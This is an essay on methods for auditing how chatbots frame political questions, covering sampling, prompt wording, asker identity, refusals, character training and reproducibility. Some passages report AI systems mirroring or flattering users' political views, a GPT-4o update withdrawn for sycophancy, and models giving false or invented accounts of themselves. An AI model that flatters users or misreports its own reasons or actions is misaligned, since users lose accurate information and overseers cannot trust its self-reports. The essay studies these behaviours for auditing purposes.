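In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether anything there has a real mind. He also argues that each quasi-agent belongs to a conversation thread, not to the model as a whole. On this view, 200 answers from separate conversations come from 200 similar quasi-agents. So if one answer calls a rent cap unfair to landlords and another calls the lack of one unfair to tenants, the analyst should not read the pair as ambivalence, as they might if one interviewee had said both.

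### What developers publish about political answers

Interpretation also depends on knowing how a text was produced. Braun and Clarke ask researchers to describe their dataset and its setting in detail. For a magazine, that would include the publisher, the date and the intended readers. For a chatbot, much of the equivalent information is in the developer's rules and training methods, which companies publish only in part.

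According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic includes these aims in the system prompt for its own app, but businesses that use the model through the API don't have to adopt them.

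Anthropic also uses character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that better match a set of traits. The traits are written in the first person, like a character's principles. In one, the speaker tries to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. In another, the speaker describes their role as "to inform".

OpenAI states that ChatGPT should be objective by default, "with the user in control", and refers readers to its Model Spec, its published principles for how its models should behave. Its staff also wrote reference responses to illustrate that standard and used them to develop their bias test. These responses could be more useful to an analyst than the principle, since "objective" can describe answers with very different frames.

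An auditor can learn from public sources what a developer was aiming for, but seldom exactly what it did to the version under study. Anthropic gives examples of the character traits it trains into Claude and says that it regularly revises them, but doesn't specify which traits it used for which version. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes character training as "effectively unstudied in the academic literature" and releases an open method for it. Public research had still barely explored the subject by mid-2026, according to the RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*. The lecture adds that companies make small changes to a model's personality over time, which public evaluations often don't highlight.

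### When an interpretation competes with a documented cause

Suppose an auditor asks Claude whether the country should lower the voting age to 16 and gets several answers like this invented one:

> Supporters want young people to have a say in decisions that will shape their lives, while opponents want voters to have enough experience to judge those decisions. Both care about the health of democracy, and many people see merit in each view.

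The analyst writes the latent code "the model avoids conflict". A colleague objects that Anthropic trained Claude to present different perspectives without taking sides, so there is nothing to interpret.

The colleague has a point about the wording, because the code attributes a temperament to the model, as if it were a person who hated arguments. Three sentences are poor evidence of a temperament, and Anthropic's published aims offer a simpler explanation of why the answer gives two sides and no verdict.

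But those aims don't account for the whole answer. Another answer could also give two sides and no verdict by reporting that supporters think it unjust to tax working 16-year-olds who cannot vote, and that opponents suspect supporters of recruiting voters for their own party. The conflict would then be obvious. The instruction to present several views therefore doesn't explain the sentence "Both care about the health of democracy", which presents a dispute over power as a disagreement between people with a common goal. The analyst could replace the original code with "opponents share a goal", which describes the text and which anyone can check against the answer.

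The original code, "avoids conflict", may also be partly right. Anthropic's traits include rejecting rhetoric that could "sow division" and believing that it isn't the speaker's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Rewarding such answers may well produce a character that smooths over disagreements. In that case, the training would explain how the habit arose, and the code would describe it fairly.

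A published aim also does not prove what caused an answer. In Anthropic's tests, which included many requests for one-sided pieces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 per cent of its responses. An auditor could check the influence of the system prompt by collecting answers with and without it. The influence of a trait is harder to check, because outsiders cannot retrain Claude. They could use the method from Maiya and colleagues to train an open model on a similar trait and see whether phrases like "both care about" become more common. Even an increase would show only that such training can have this effect.

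Knowing the cause would still not settle what the answer conveys, because the person who asked about the voting age sees only the answer's three sentences, not the training documents. A newspaper's rule that reporters quote both parties explains why an article contains two quotations, but readers can still conclude that the dispute has only two sides. The cause changes what a text conveys only for readers who know about it. Someone who regards the chatbot as a neutral expert may accept that both camps care about democracy, while someone who has read Anthropic's list of traits may dismiss the line as corporate caution.

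Critical analysts should be cautious about claiming that a frame in an ordinary answer shapes public opinion. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed policy issues with language models. Telling a model to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no persuasive effect when models conversed without such instructions. However, the experiment measured attitudes towards policies, so ordinary answers could still affect what people think a dispute is about.

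An analyst who reads the developer's rules first will tend to see obedience to them throughout the answers. It is probably better to code the answers before reading the rules, then record in the reflexive journal which codes changed as a result.

### Asking the model what it meant

A researcher who is unsure what an interviewee meant can go back and ask. Some qualitative researchers do this formally through member checking, in which participants comment on the researcher's account of what they said. An auditor can also ask a chatbot why it mentioned the health of democracy, and will get a fluent reply.

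Shanahan and colleagues give an example that suggests why a chatbot's explanation of an earlier answer may be worth little. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions, the chatbot doesn't choose one. It generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Its explanation of an earlier answer could likewise be a plausible story composed afterwards.

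Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training, and they note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its object in hidden notes. Many current systems write out reasoning before they answer. But Debevc and colleagues found that requiring written reasoning before a multiple-choice answer systematically changed the political positions they measured. The reasoning therefore affects the model's position, rather than only reporting one it would have taken anyway.

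Models also make false statements about themselves. Marks and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These extreme examples involve invented facts, not the reasons behind a political answer. Models can be accurate about themselves in some ways. Post-trained models can recognise their own writing from a sentence or two, but that is a different ability from identifying why they wrote it.

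Character training also makes Claude's explanations of its own wording harder to interpret. If Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answers that fit the principle of informing without persuading, Claude may well cite that principle when someone asks about its wording. The explanation would match Anthropic's documents and might even be correct, but the match would not show that Claude had access to what caused that particular sentence.

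An auditor can test such explanations by regenerating each one 20 times and checking whether the reasons stay the same. The auditor can also add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "emphasise common ground", and compare the explanations with and without it. If the instruction changes the answers but not the reasons the model gives, those reasons omit something that affected the answers. Passing both tests would make an explanation more credible but would not prove it.

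Reflexive thematic analysis doesn't require member checking, in which participants review the researcher's interpretations. Braun and Clarke note that member checking does not fit all qualitative research, although many quality guidelines recommend it. Researchers who study people sometimes omit it on principle. *Communicating unexpected news to pregnant people living with mental health conditions*, a reflexive study of healthcare professionals' views, did not use it because it conflicted with the method's assumptions about interpretation. The lack of a speaker to consult is therefore a smaller loss for this method than for one that treats the participant as the final authority.

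A chatbot's explanations of its answers can still be useful as further texts to analyse. Users who ask why an answer seemed slanted will receive such explanations, and an auditor can code them to find out how the chatbot presents its own fairness.

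## What counts as a pattern when every answer is a sample?

If an auditor regenerates a chatbot's answer 20 times, the 20 texts can count as 20 pieces of evidence or as something closer to one, depending on what the auditor wants to claim.

Recurrence matters in interview research because the interviewees are separate people. If 12 patients who have never met all describe their doctor as too busy to listen, they probably share an experience, or at least a way of talking about doctors. A hundred answers from one model to the same prompt, however, differ only because the software picked different words at random. The closest human equivalent would be one person answering the same question 100 times with no memory of the earlier answers.

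### What 100 answers can support

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" in 100 separate conversations, and 90 of the answers present the disagreement as a matter of missing information. The auditor can claim that this model usually frames this question this way. The 100 answers count as 100 observations for that claim, and the margin of error is about six percentage points.

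If the auditor wants to claim that the model frames immigration disputes this way in general, answers to other immigration questions matter too. "Is it fair to deport people who arrived as children?" might produce the theme in only 10 answers out of 100. Statisticians call observations that share a source a cluster. For the general claim, 100 answers to the same question form a single cluster.

A standard formula converts a cluster into the number of independent observations it is worth:

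effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of answers and r is the similarity within a cluster, measured as the share of total variation that lies between clusters. If r is 0, two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and every answer counts in full. If r is 1, all answers to a question are the same, and together they count as one answer. With n = 100 and r = 0.6, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.6), or about 1.7.

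The formula comes from comparing two variances. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance for n answers from one cluster as (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r). The extra factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. As n grows, this variance approaches σ² × r rather than zero, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 0.6, the limit is 1.67, and a thousand answers would be hardly more informative than a hundred.

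A value of 0.6 for r is plausible. Suppose half of immigration questions produce the theme in 90 per cent of answers and the other half in 10 per cent. The overall rate is 50 per cent, so a single yes-or-no observation has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The variance between questions is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so r is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64. An auditor who picked one of these questions would report a rate near 90 or near 10 per cent, and could not discover the overall rate by repeating that question, however many times they did so.

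Measured values of r vary a good deal. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same test items ten times each. On one benchmark r lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four chatbots to recommend estate agents and similar professionals. There r was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Neither study measured political frames, so an auditor would have to estimate r from the corpus being audited, which requires more than one question.

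An auditor who can read only 100 answers can spread them in several ways. This table assumes that r is 0.6:

| Questions | Answers to each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 29 |
| 50 | 2 | 63 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

An auditor with one answer per question cannot tell a typical answer from a fluke, even though the last row looks best. The questions also have to differ in substance, because twenty rewordings of the question about admitting fewer immigrants would largely repeat one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that when a test contains 25 prompts from each template, even an r of 0.1 cuts the effective sample size to about 29 per cent of the nominal one. The formula also assumes that the auditor drew the questions at random from the set that the claim is about, so it can't correct for questions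 chosen because they seemed likely to produce a scandal.

### What repetition is good for

Repeating a question helps auditors find rare answers. If a frame occurs in 3 per cent of answers, an auditor who collects 20 answers has a 46 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and one who collects 100 has a 95 per cent chance. Even a frame this rare would reach about 30,000 people if a million asked the question.

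Answers do seem to have this kind of long tail. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that repeated answers from one model to an open-ended request were highly alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. One of its examples was metaphors for time, which it described as falling into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time-metaphor test with 15 newer models and 750 answers. About 80 per cent compared time to a river, but the rest of the material was spread across less common images, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors to choose from.

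Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the similarity score, which a program computes by turning each text into a list of numbers. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs they had identified as expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, because answers to one prompt share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. An auditor therefore shouldn't use this score as r in the formula, or treat a high score as evidence of a shared frame. Two answers on rent control, one about the shortage of homes and one about displaced families, might well score as near-duplicates.

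Some early chatbots' answers varied so much between runs that the variation was itself a finding. In October 2023, for *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) had four people ask three chatbots the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation, each time in a new chat. The researchers compared every answer with an expert baseline. Two runs of Bing Chat received different accuracy ratings on 53 per cent of the questions, while two runs of Perplexity differed on only 3 per cent. One run of Google Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, and another treated it as a realistic possibility.

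Models' stances now vary less between repeated answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and checked how often they took opposite sides of an issue. In free text, this happened for at most 2.2 per cent of prompts with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, though Qwen 3.6 27B reached 17.4 per cent on questions with a built-in political premise. Even when a model's stance stays the same, its framing may still change from one answer to the next.

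### How the question shapes the answer

In an interview, the researcher's questions influence what people say, and a careful analyst allows for that. A model's answer depends on the question even more directly, because the question is part of the text the model continues.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured this with ten models and ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one set of questions, they swapped the vocabulary of opposing camps. One version asked whether the UK should assist "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other referred to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". They asked for multiple-choice answers and free-text answers of up to 50 words. Three language models graded the free text for stance.

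Changing the terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The effect was largest for Gaza (1.10) and smallest for immigration (0.28). In free text, the new terms switched the model to the other side of the issue in 9.8 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 1.2 per cent for the three closed ones. The 9.8 per cent figure depends heavily on the grader, because one of the three graders, used alone, would have made it 20.5 per cent.

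Premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. One question asked how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart asked how immigration depresses wages and takes American workers' jobs. A model that answers what it is asked will give very different replies to these, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap. Accepting the premise is still worth recording in a study of framing, because an answer that lists three ways immigration depresses wages, without addressing whether it does, presents the causal claim as settled.

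*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put five open survey questions to four models, 200 times in each of three conditions. Compared with repeating the original wording, varying the spaces and punctuation left the variety of answers almost unchanged. Drawing at random from ten paraphrases usually increased it, and the average increase was equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common answers by 2.7. The increase was greatest where the original wording had produced the least variety, so rephrasing is most useful for questions that seem to have only one answer.

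Broad patterns also appear to survive rewording. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions. Paraphrasing the prompt flipped some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall political pattern held. An auditor can reasonably hope that themes will hold too, if the corpus contains enough wordings to check.

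### How the asker shapes the answer

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how changing one sentence about the asker affected models' answers. They collected 30,990 multiple-choice responses from six models, including answers to 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of those questions. After the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. The equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

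Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models had already assumed the unidentified asker was on the left. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. But part of the imbalance may arise because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has less room to move left.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. They gave the models short biographies of the user, and in six of the eight models they could analyse, a liberal user moved the answers further than a conservative one did. They measured these shifts against answers to a user who claimed to be politically neutral. If models do respond to an unidentified asker as they would to a progressive, a claim of neutrality would itself move the answers to the right, leaving more room for a liberal biography to move them left. That could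 reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it. Until somebody does, an auditor should specify the asker in every baseline, because a prompt with no stated asker isn't necessarily neutral.

Because few people open a conversation by declaring their party, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* revealed the user's politics gradually. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a user stated views on a topic over several turns, then asked the test question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The study calls this mirroring. Some systems didn't mirror users' opinions on abortion, but all six did on pineapple as a pizza topping, so they were evidently capable of it.

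Stance scores don't show whether the reasoning changes too. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied the reasoning by reading the answers. They gave ChatGPT accounts Republican or Democratic views on four issues, either as custom instructions or through the memory feature, which carries details from one conversation to the next. Then they asked about other subjects. When they asked for three ways to improve America, both accounts with stored memories recommended education. The Republican account was told to teach national history, values and civics to bridge divisions, and the Democratic one to fund schools in underserved areas and make college affordable. A domain summary headed "education" would have hidden this difference.

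They put most questions to each account only once, which weakens their study. By their measure of shared words, answers from the two Republican versions were no more alike (0.23) than answers from the Republican and Democratic accounts with memory (0.24). Some of the contrasts they describe may therefore be ordinary variation between any two answers.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a field audit designed to distinguish the effects of memory from random variation. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory show how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, and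 any effect of memory has to exceed that variation.

Memory changed the slant of answers, but only slightly. Two language models rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale. An answer with memory differed from one without by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Answers with memory also leaned a little towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers attribute the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary, and the effects are far smaller than those of a declared party. They suggest that personalisation works more through framing than through open advice, which makes it a good subject for close reading.

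Auditors without 160 volunteers can use factual questions as a baseline. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) also varied the user's stated identity, and its baseline was plain factual questions about how the election worked. Answers to such questions should hardly depend on who asks, so if answers to political questions vary more, the difference needs an explanation.

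### Refusals and stock phrases

Auditors often discard refusals or score them at the midpoint of a scale, and both choices can distort the result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Gemma refused to take a position on abortion in all 900 of its answers. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Scoring refusals at the midpoint makes both systems look centrist, although only Claude treated users differently.

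Discarding refusals is risky when one group of users receives more of them. In a study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 47 per cent of conservative users and 37 per cent of liberal ones. The estimated effect of ideology was 1.06 points across all usable answers, and 0.90 when the researchers compared only questions the model had answered for both kinds of user. They dropped Gemini from that part of the analysis.

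Most of Gemini's unusable replies were overviews of the issue that gave no rating. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* likewise counts an answer as a refusal if it describes the sides without endorsing one. That is sensible in a study of stance, but anyone reusing such data to audit framing should check that it still includes these overviews.

Even a short refusal can contain a frame, so an analyst can code it like any other text. Suppose one chatbot declines a question on abortion with "This is a deeply personal decision", and another with "I don't take sides on political issues". The first treats abortion as a private choice, which is close to what one side of the dispute believes, while the second treats it as a public question with sides.

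DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but only after it had replied to the user's opinions. Its last reply to those opinions averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. An auditor who kept only the final answers would miss this difference, so the corpus for a study of longer conversations should include every reply.

Identical refusals can also look like consistency. If a model declines a question ten times, there are no scores from which to calculate variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the variation in such cases as undefined, which prevents a model that never answers from being counted as perfectly consistent.

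Stock phrases pose a similar problem. If 180 of 200 model answers end with "reasonable people disagree", the auditor has found one habit, whereas 180 of 200 interviewees independently ending that way would reveal something remarkable about their culture. The count still indicates how many users will read the phrase, but it doesn't make the interpretation of the phrase any more secure. It is better to code the phrase once, carefully, and then check where it appears than to skip it as boilerplate. The phrase is a general habit of politeness if it closes answers about pizza as well as abortion. But if it appears under abortion and not under climate change, the answers are framing the first as open to dispute and the second as settled.

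### Changing one word

Interviewers can rarely test an interpretation by repeating a question with a small change, because the interviewee remembers the first version, wonders why the question has come up again, and tries to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky had to give their two descriptions of the disease programmes to different groups of people. A model in a new conversation, with memory off, has no record of the earlier question, so an auditor can send it a counterfactual prompt pair (two prompts that differ in only one feature) as often as the budget allows.

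This offers a way to tell whether the emphasis on numbers in the invented immigration answers came from the model or the prompt. The auditor could ask both "Should the country change its immigration levels?" and "Should the country change its immigration laws?" If answers to the second question still focus on how many people to admit, the model tends to treat immigration as a question of numbers. If they turn to who qualifies and what happens after arrival, the original question supplied the emphasis, and the auditor should drop the theme.

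A more general interpretation needs more pairs. Suppose an analyst suspects that mentioning money leads a model to present disagreement as missing information. The auditor writes 20 pairs on different subjects, such as "Should the country spend less on prisons?" and "Should the country rely less on prisons?", and collects ten answers to each version. The auditor then counts pairs rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question aren't independent. If the theme is more common in the "spend" version of 17 of the 20 pairs, the result supports the suspicion. If the word made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 400 tries. Törnberg and Schimmel apply the same reasoning to models. All six models showed the same imbalance, which chance alone would produce in 2 cases out of 64.

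Whoever codes the answers should not know which version produced them. Models tend to repeat the user's words, so the auditor may have to blank out "spend" and "rely" first. The auditor should also write the pairs before seeing any answers to them, and should collect new answers for the test because the analyst built the theme to fit the original corpus.

A difference between the answers in a pair still needs interpreting. "Unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation" make different claims about what happened, so a model that answers them differently may be responding to those claims and not to the terms' political connotations. Swapping the parties, for example by asking about landlords' duties to tenants and tenants' duties to landlords, has the same difficulty, since the law may treat the two differently. The pair shows that the changed words affected the answer, but the auditor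 still has to argue whether they should have.

### Building the corpus

The auditor first decides which questions the findings should cover. "Immigration questions that British adults put to chatbots" is a usable definition because someone could list such questions, preferably from real chat logs, and draw from the list at random. "Politics" is too broad to list this way. With a narrower definition, the auditor can support the findings with few enough answers for one person to read twice.

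For an audit of immigration answers from one model, the corpus might look like this:

| Part | Questions | Versions of each | Answers to each version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 30 | 2 paraphrases | 2 | 120 |
| Repeats | 2 | 1 | 40 | 80 |
| Askers | 10 | 2 stated identities | 2 | 40 |

At 300 words each, these 240 answers come to 72,000 words, about the length of a novel. The first part supports claims about immigration questions in general. It has four answers to each question, so if the correlation between answers to the same question (r) is 0.6, all the answers in this part together carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. The repeats are for finding rare frames. A frame that occurs in 5 per cent of answers has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 40. The third part shows whether the frame changes with the asker's stated identity. Its questions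 should come from the first part, which supplies answers without a stated identity for comparison. Tests with counterfactual pairs come once there are themes to test.

Each answer should come from a new conversation with memory off, unless the auditor is studying memory. The auditor should ideally collect all the answers within a few days, because companies change their models without much notice. The auditor should keep every reply and label it as an answer, an overview without a verdict, an open refusal, a fixed message from a filter or a technical failure. If refusals are more common for one wording or one kind of asker, the auditor should report that as a finding.

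The analyst should keep answers to the same question from dominating the reading, because forty near-identical answers in a row will make almost any idea look like a theme. It helps to shuffle the corpus and to leave the repeated answers until after developing themes from the wider set.

When reporting a theme, the auditor can say how many questions produced it and how regularly it appeared in the answers to each. "In 22 of 30 questions, and in every answer to nine of them" means something different from "in 88 of 240 answers", which could come almost entirely from two questions asked 40 times each. Neither figure has to pass a threshold. A theme that appears under a single question may still be the most important one in the corpus, but the auditor has to present it as a finding about that question.

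## Can a second team reproduce the audit?

Suppose an auditor collects 240 answers about immigration from each of two chatbots and reports that Model A presents disagreement as missing information more often than Model B. The developer of Model A doubts this and hires a second team, which could check the report in four ways. It could follow the recorded reasoning from the answers to the themes and judge whether each step makes sense. It could give the same 480 answers to new analysts and see whether they develop the same themes. It could put the questions to both models again and collect an equivalent set of answers. Or it could test only the conclusion by checking whether Model A still uses this frame more often than Model B.

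The second team can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose the auditor found the theme in Model A's answers to 22 of 30 questions and in Model B's answers to 15. A stricter team might find it in 14 and 7. The two teams would disagree about how common the theme is but agree that Model A uses it more.

| What the second team tries | What it needs | What reflexive thematic analysis promises |
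|---|---|---|
| Follow the reasoning | notes, codes, discarded themes, reasons for changes | the analyst states their assumptions and describes what they did |
| Reach the same themes | the whole corpus | nothing, because a different analyst may develop different themes |
| Collect an equivalent corpus | the prompts, the settings and the same models | nothing, because the method begins once there are texts |
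| Reach the same verdict | one standard for both models | nothing, because comparison is not what the six phases are for |

Keele University's guide *Reproducibility & replication* sets "auditability" as the standard for qualitative work. Another researcher should be able to trace the reasoning behind the findings, but is not expected to obtain the same results. Braun and Clarke go further and write that a research team is "not required or even desirable for quality" in reflexive work.

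Even one analyst can fail to repeat an analysis. Between the two rounds of coding in the child protection study, Eileen Joy replaced Michel Foucault's ideas about how states govern populations with the concept of epistemic power, which concerns whose knowledge counts. Some codes were then no longer relevant. Joy and colleagues present the change as an improvement, and it may well have been one, but a second team that had faithfully reproduced the first analysis would have reached conclusions that Joy no longer held.

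### Several analysts, one set of texts

*The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (Armstrong et al., 1997) describes how six researchers independently analysed the transcript of one focus group. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

Armstrong and colleagues took the differences as evidence that qualitative research is inherently subjective. In *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, the psychologist Lakens (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same paper and thinks the agreement on themes is what matters. The differences came mainly from some researchers summarising at a higher level than others, which better instructions could fix.

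Lakens may be right about that transcript, but packaging is harder to dismiss in a study of framing. Two analysts who both list "wages" agree on a topic but may still disagree about the frame, which the audit is meant to describe.

More recent evidence is encouraging. Lakens was impressed by a study in which Makel and colleagues had two teams separately analyse what education researchers wrote about good and bad research practices. In what appears to be the published version, Peters and colleagues report 1,488 respondents and describe all the major categories as similar or related across the teams, although the teams used different analytic approaches. But Makel and colleagues limited their conclusion to teams "with similar positionality", meaning similar backgrounds and standpoints. This limit matters in a political audit because the people most likely to order a second analysis are those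 who think the first analyst had the wrong standpoint.

The largest experiment of this kind is *Different Researchers, Different Results?* (Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues, 2023). In it, 65 students and seven researchers coded material about computer security advice, mostly in pairs. Some pairs coded interviews about whether such advice was effective, realistic and trustworthy, while others coded short survey answers that just listed pieces of advice. Each pair that coded interviews finished by mapping its most important concepts.

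All the researchers' maps and most of the students' maps included the three main concepts of effectiveness, realism and trust. The analysts had been given those concepts in their research questions, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. Ortloff and colleagues counted 27 further concepts below these, few of which appeared on most maps. They were generous in judging whether a concept was present, and they describe their results as an upper limit on similarity.

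The median agreement score was 0.41 for the interviews and 0.70 for the survey answers. Agreement on model answers to contested questions would probably fall between the two, because these answers are short and tidy like the survey answers, but the latent codes that matter for framing require at least as much interpretation as the interviews did.

In all but one of the groups that coded interviews, between 5 and 67 per cent of the concepts on the final map appeared in neither partner's first codebook. The average was 35 per cent. Some of these concepts will have come from reading further interviews, but the partners also influenced each other, so a pair can't be treated as a more reliable version of one analyst.

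One pair of researchers added a main concept they had not been given, the process of adopting security advice. Both described themselves as social constructionists, while another pair favoured positivism. This fits the idea that an analyst's philosophy affects the themes, but the pair also came from a different institution, and one pair is too few to separate the two explanations.

Analysts can also disagree about which stretches of text to code. Lakens cites a 2013 study by Campbell and colleagues in which coders of long interviews agreed only 54 per cent of the time on average, even with a detailed codebook. Campbell and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to coders marking different stretches of text. Agreement rose to 96 per cent after discussion, though coders can also reach agreement by deferring to one another. An auditor of model answers can avoid most disagreements about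 which text to mark by having everyone code whole answers or single sentences.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), three teams coded interviews under different protocols and reached similar interpretations. The researchers consider a theme better supported if all three teams identified it than if it rests on a single team's data, and they mark the difference in their report. They expect a replication to produce similar but not identical themes. That expectation seems reasonable for model answers too, although none of these experiments used reflexive thematic analysis on political text.

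Statistical research has a similar problem. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) gave the data from 100 published quantitative studies, with one claim to test from each, to at least five independent analysts per study. Only 34 per cent of the new estimates were close to the original one. However, 74 per cent of the 504 reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to agree with the original. An auditor who replaces close reading with a score will therefore still face questions about who did the analysis. But Aczel and colleagues could measure how far the results differed because all the analysts of a study tested the same stated claim. An auditor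 can make the same comparison possible by writing the verdict as a claim that a second team could find false.

### When the model has changed

Auditors can ask a chatbot the same question again, but the model that first answered it is often available only for a while. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Anyone who collected answers from that version has a corpus that nobody outside OpenAI can collect again. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether.

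Auditors can reduce the problem by using a programming interface, where developers offer dated versions of their models. A second team can request the same version until the developer retires it. The app matters most to the public, but audits of it are the hardest to repeat because users usually get whichever version the company is running that day, with a system prompt that may also have changed.

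If a model's weights are downloadable, a second team can keep a copy and run it years later. The wording of the answers may still differ, because small numerical differences between computers can change which word comes next, even at temperature zero. The new answers should still show the same frames at about the same rates. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this helps an outside team only if Anthropic lets the team prompt those models.

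An auditor can archive every prompt, reply and refusal, with the date, model version, settings and any system prompt. A second team can then follow the reasoning, develop its own themes and check the verdict against the original answers. The archive is also easier to share than interviews. Lakens notes that some of the academics he interviewed would not have wanted their opinions published. Chatbot answers don't raise this concern, but prompts from real users may contain private details.

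Once a model is no longer available, a second team can't test new prompts on it and has only the archived answers. The team might suspect, for example, that the word "fewer" in the prompt produced a theme, but nobody could check unless the first auditor had also asked the question without that word. Auditors can partly prepare for this because answers cost little to collect. They could collect twice as many as they need, including spare counterfactual prompt pairs, and set half aside unread. The second team would then have an equivalent corpus from the same models in the same week.

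A second team that has to use a newer version of the model may find the theme in fewer answers, either because the model has changed or because the team reads more strictly. To separate these explanations, the team could mix archived answers with new ones, hide the dates and code them together. If it finds the theme at the original rate in the archived answers but at a lower rate in the new ones, the model has probably changed. If the rate falls in both, the team's reading explains at least part of the difference.

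### The analyst has politics too

Critics of an unwelcome audit will say that the auditor found what their politics led them to look for. Such bias is plausible, but the best-known recent evidence for it has not held up well.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers working in 71 teams. The researchers first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then used the same data to estimate immigration's effect on public support for welfare programmes. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it. The gap was equivalent to a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. They attributed most of it to five choices about how to set up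 the analysis.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but found that they depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's classification of academic disciplines had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

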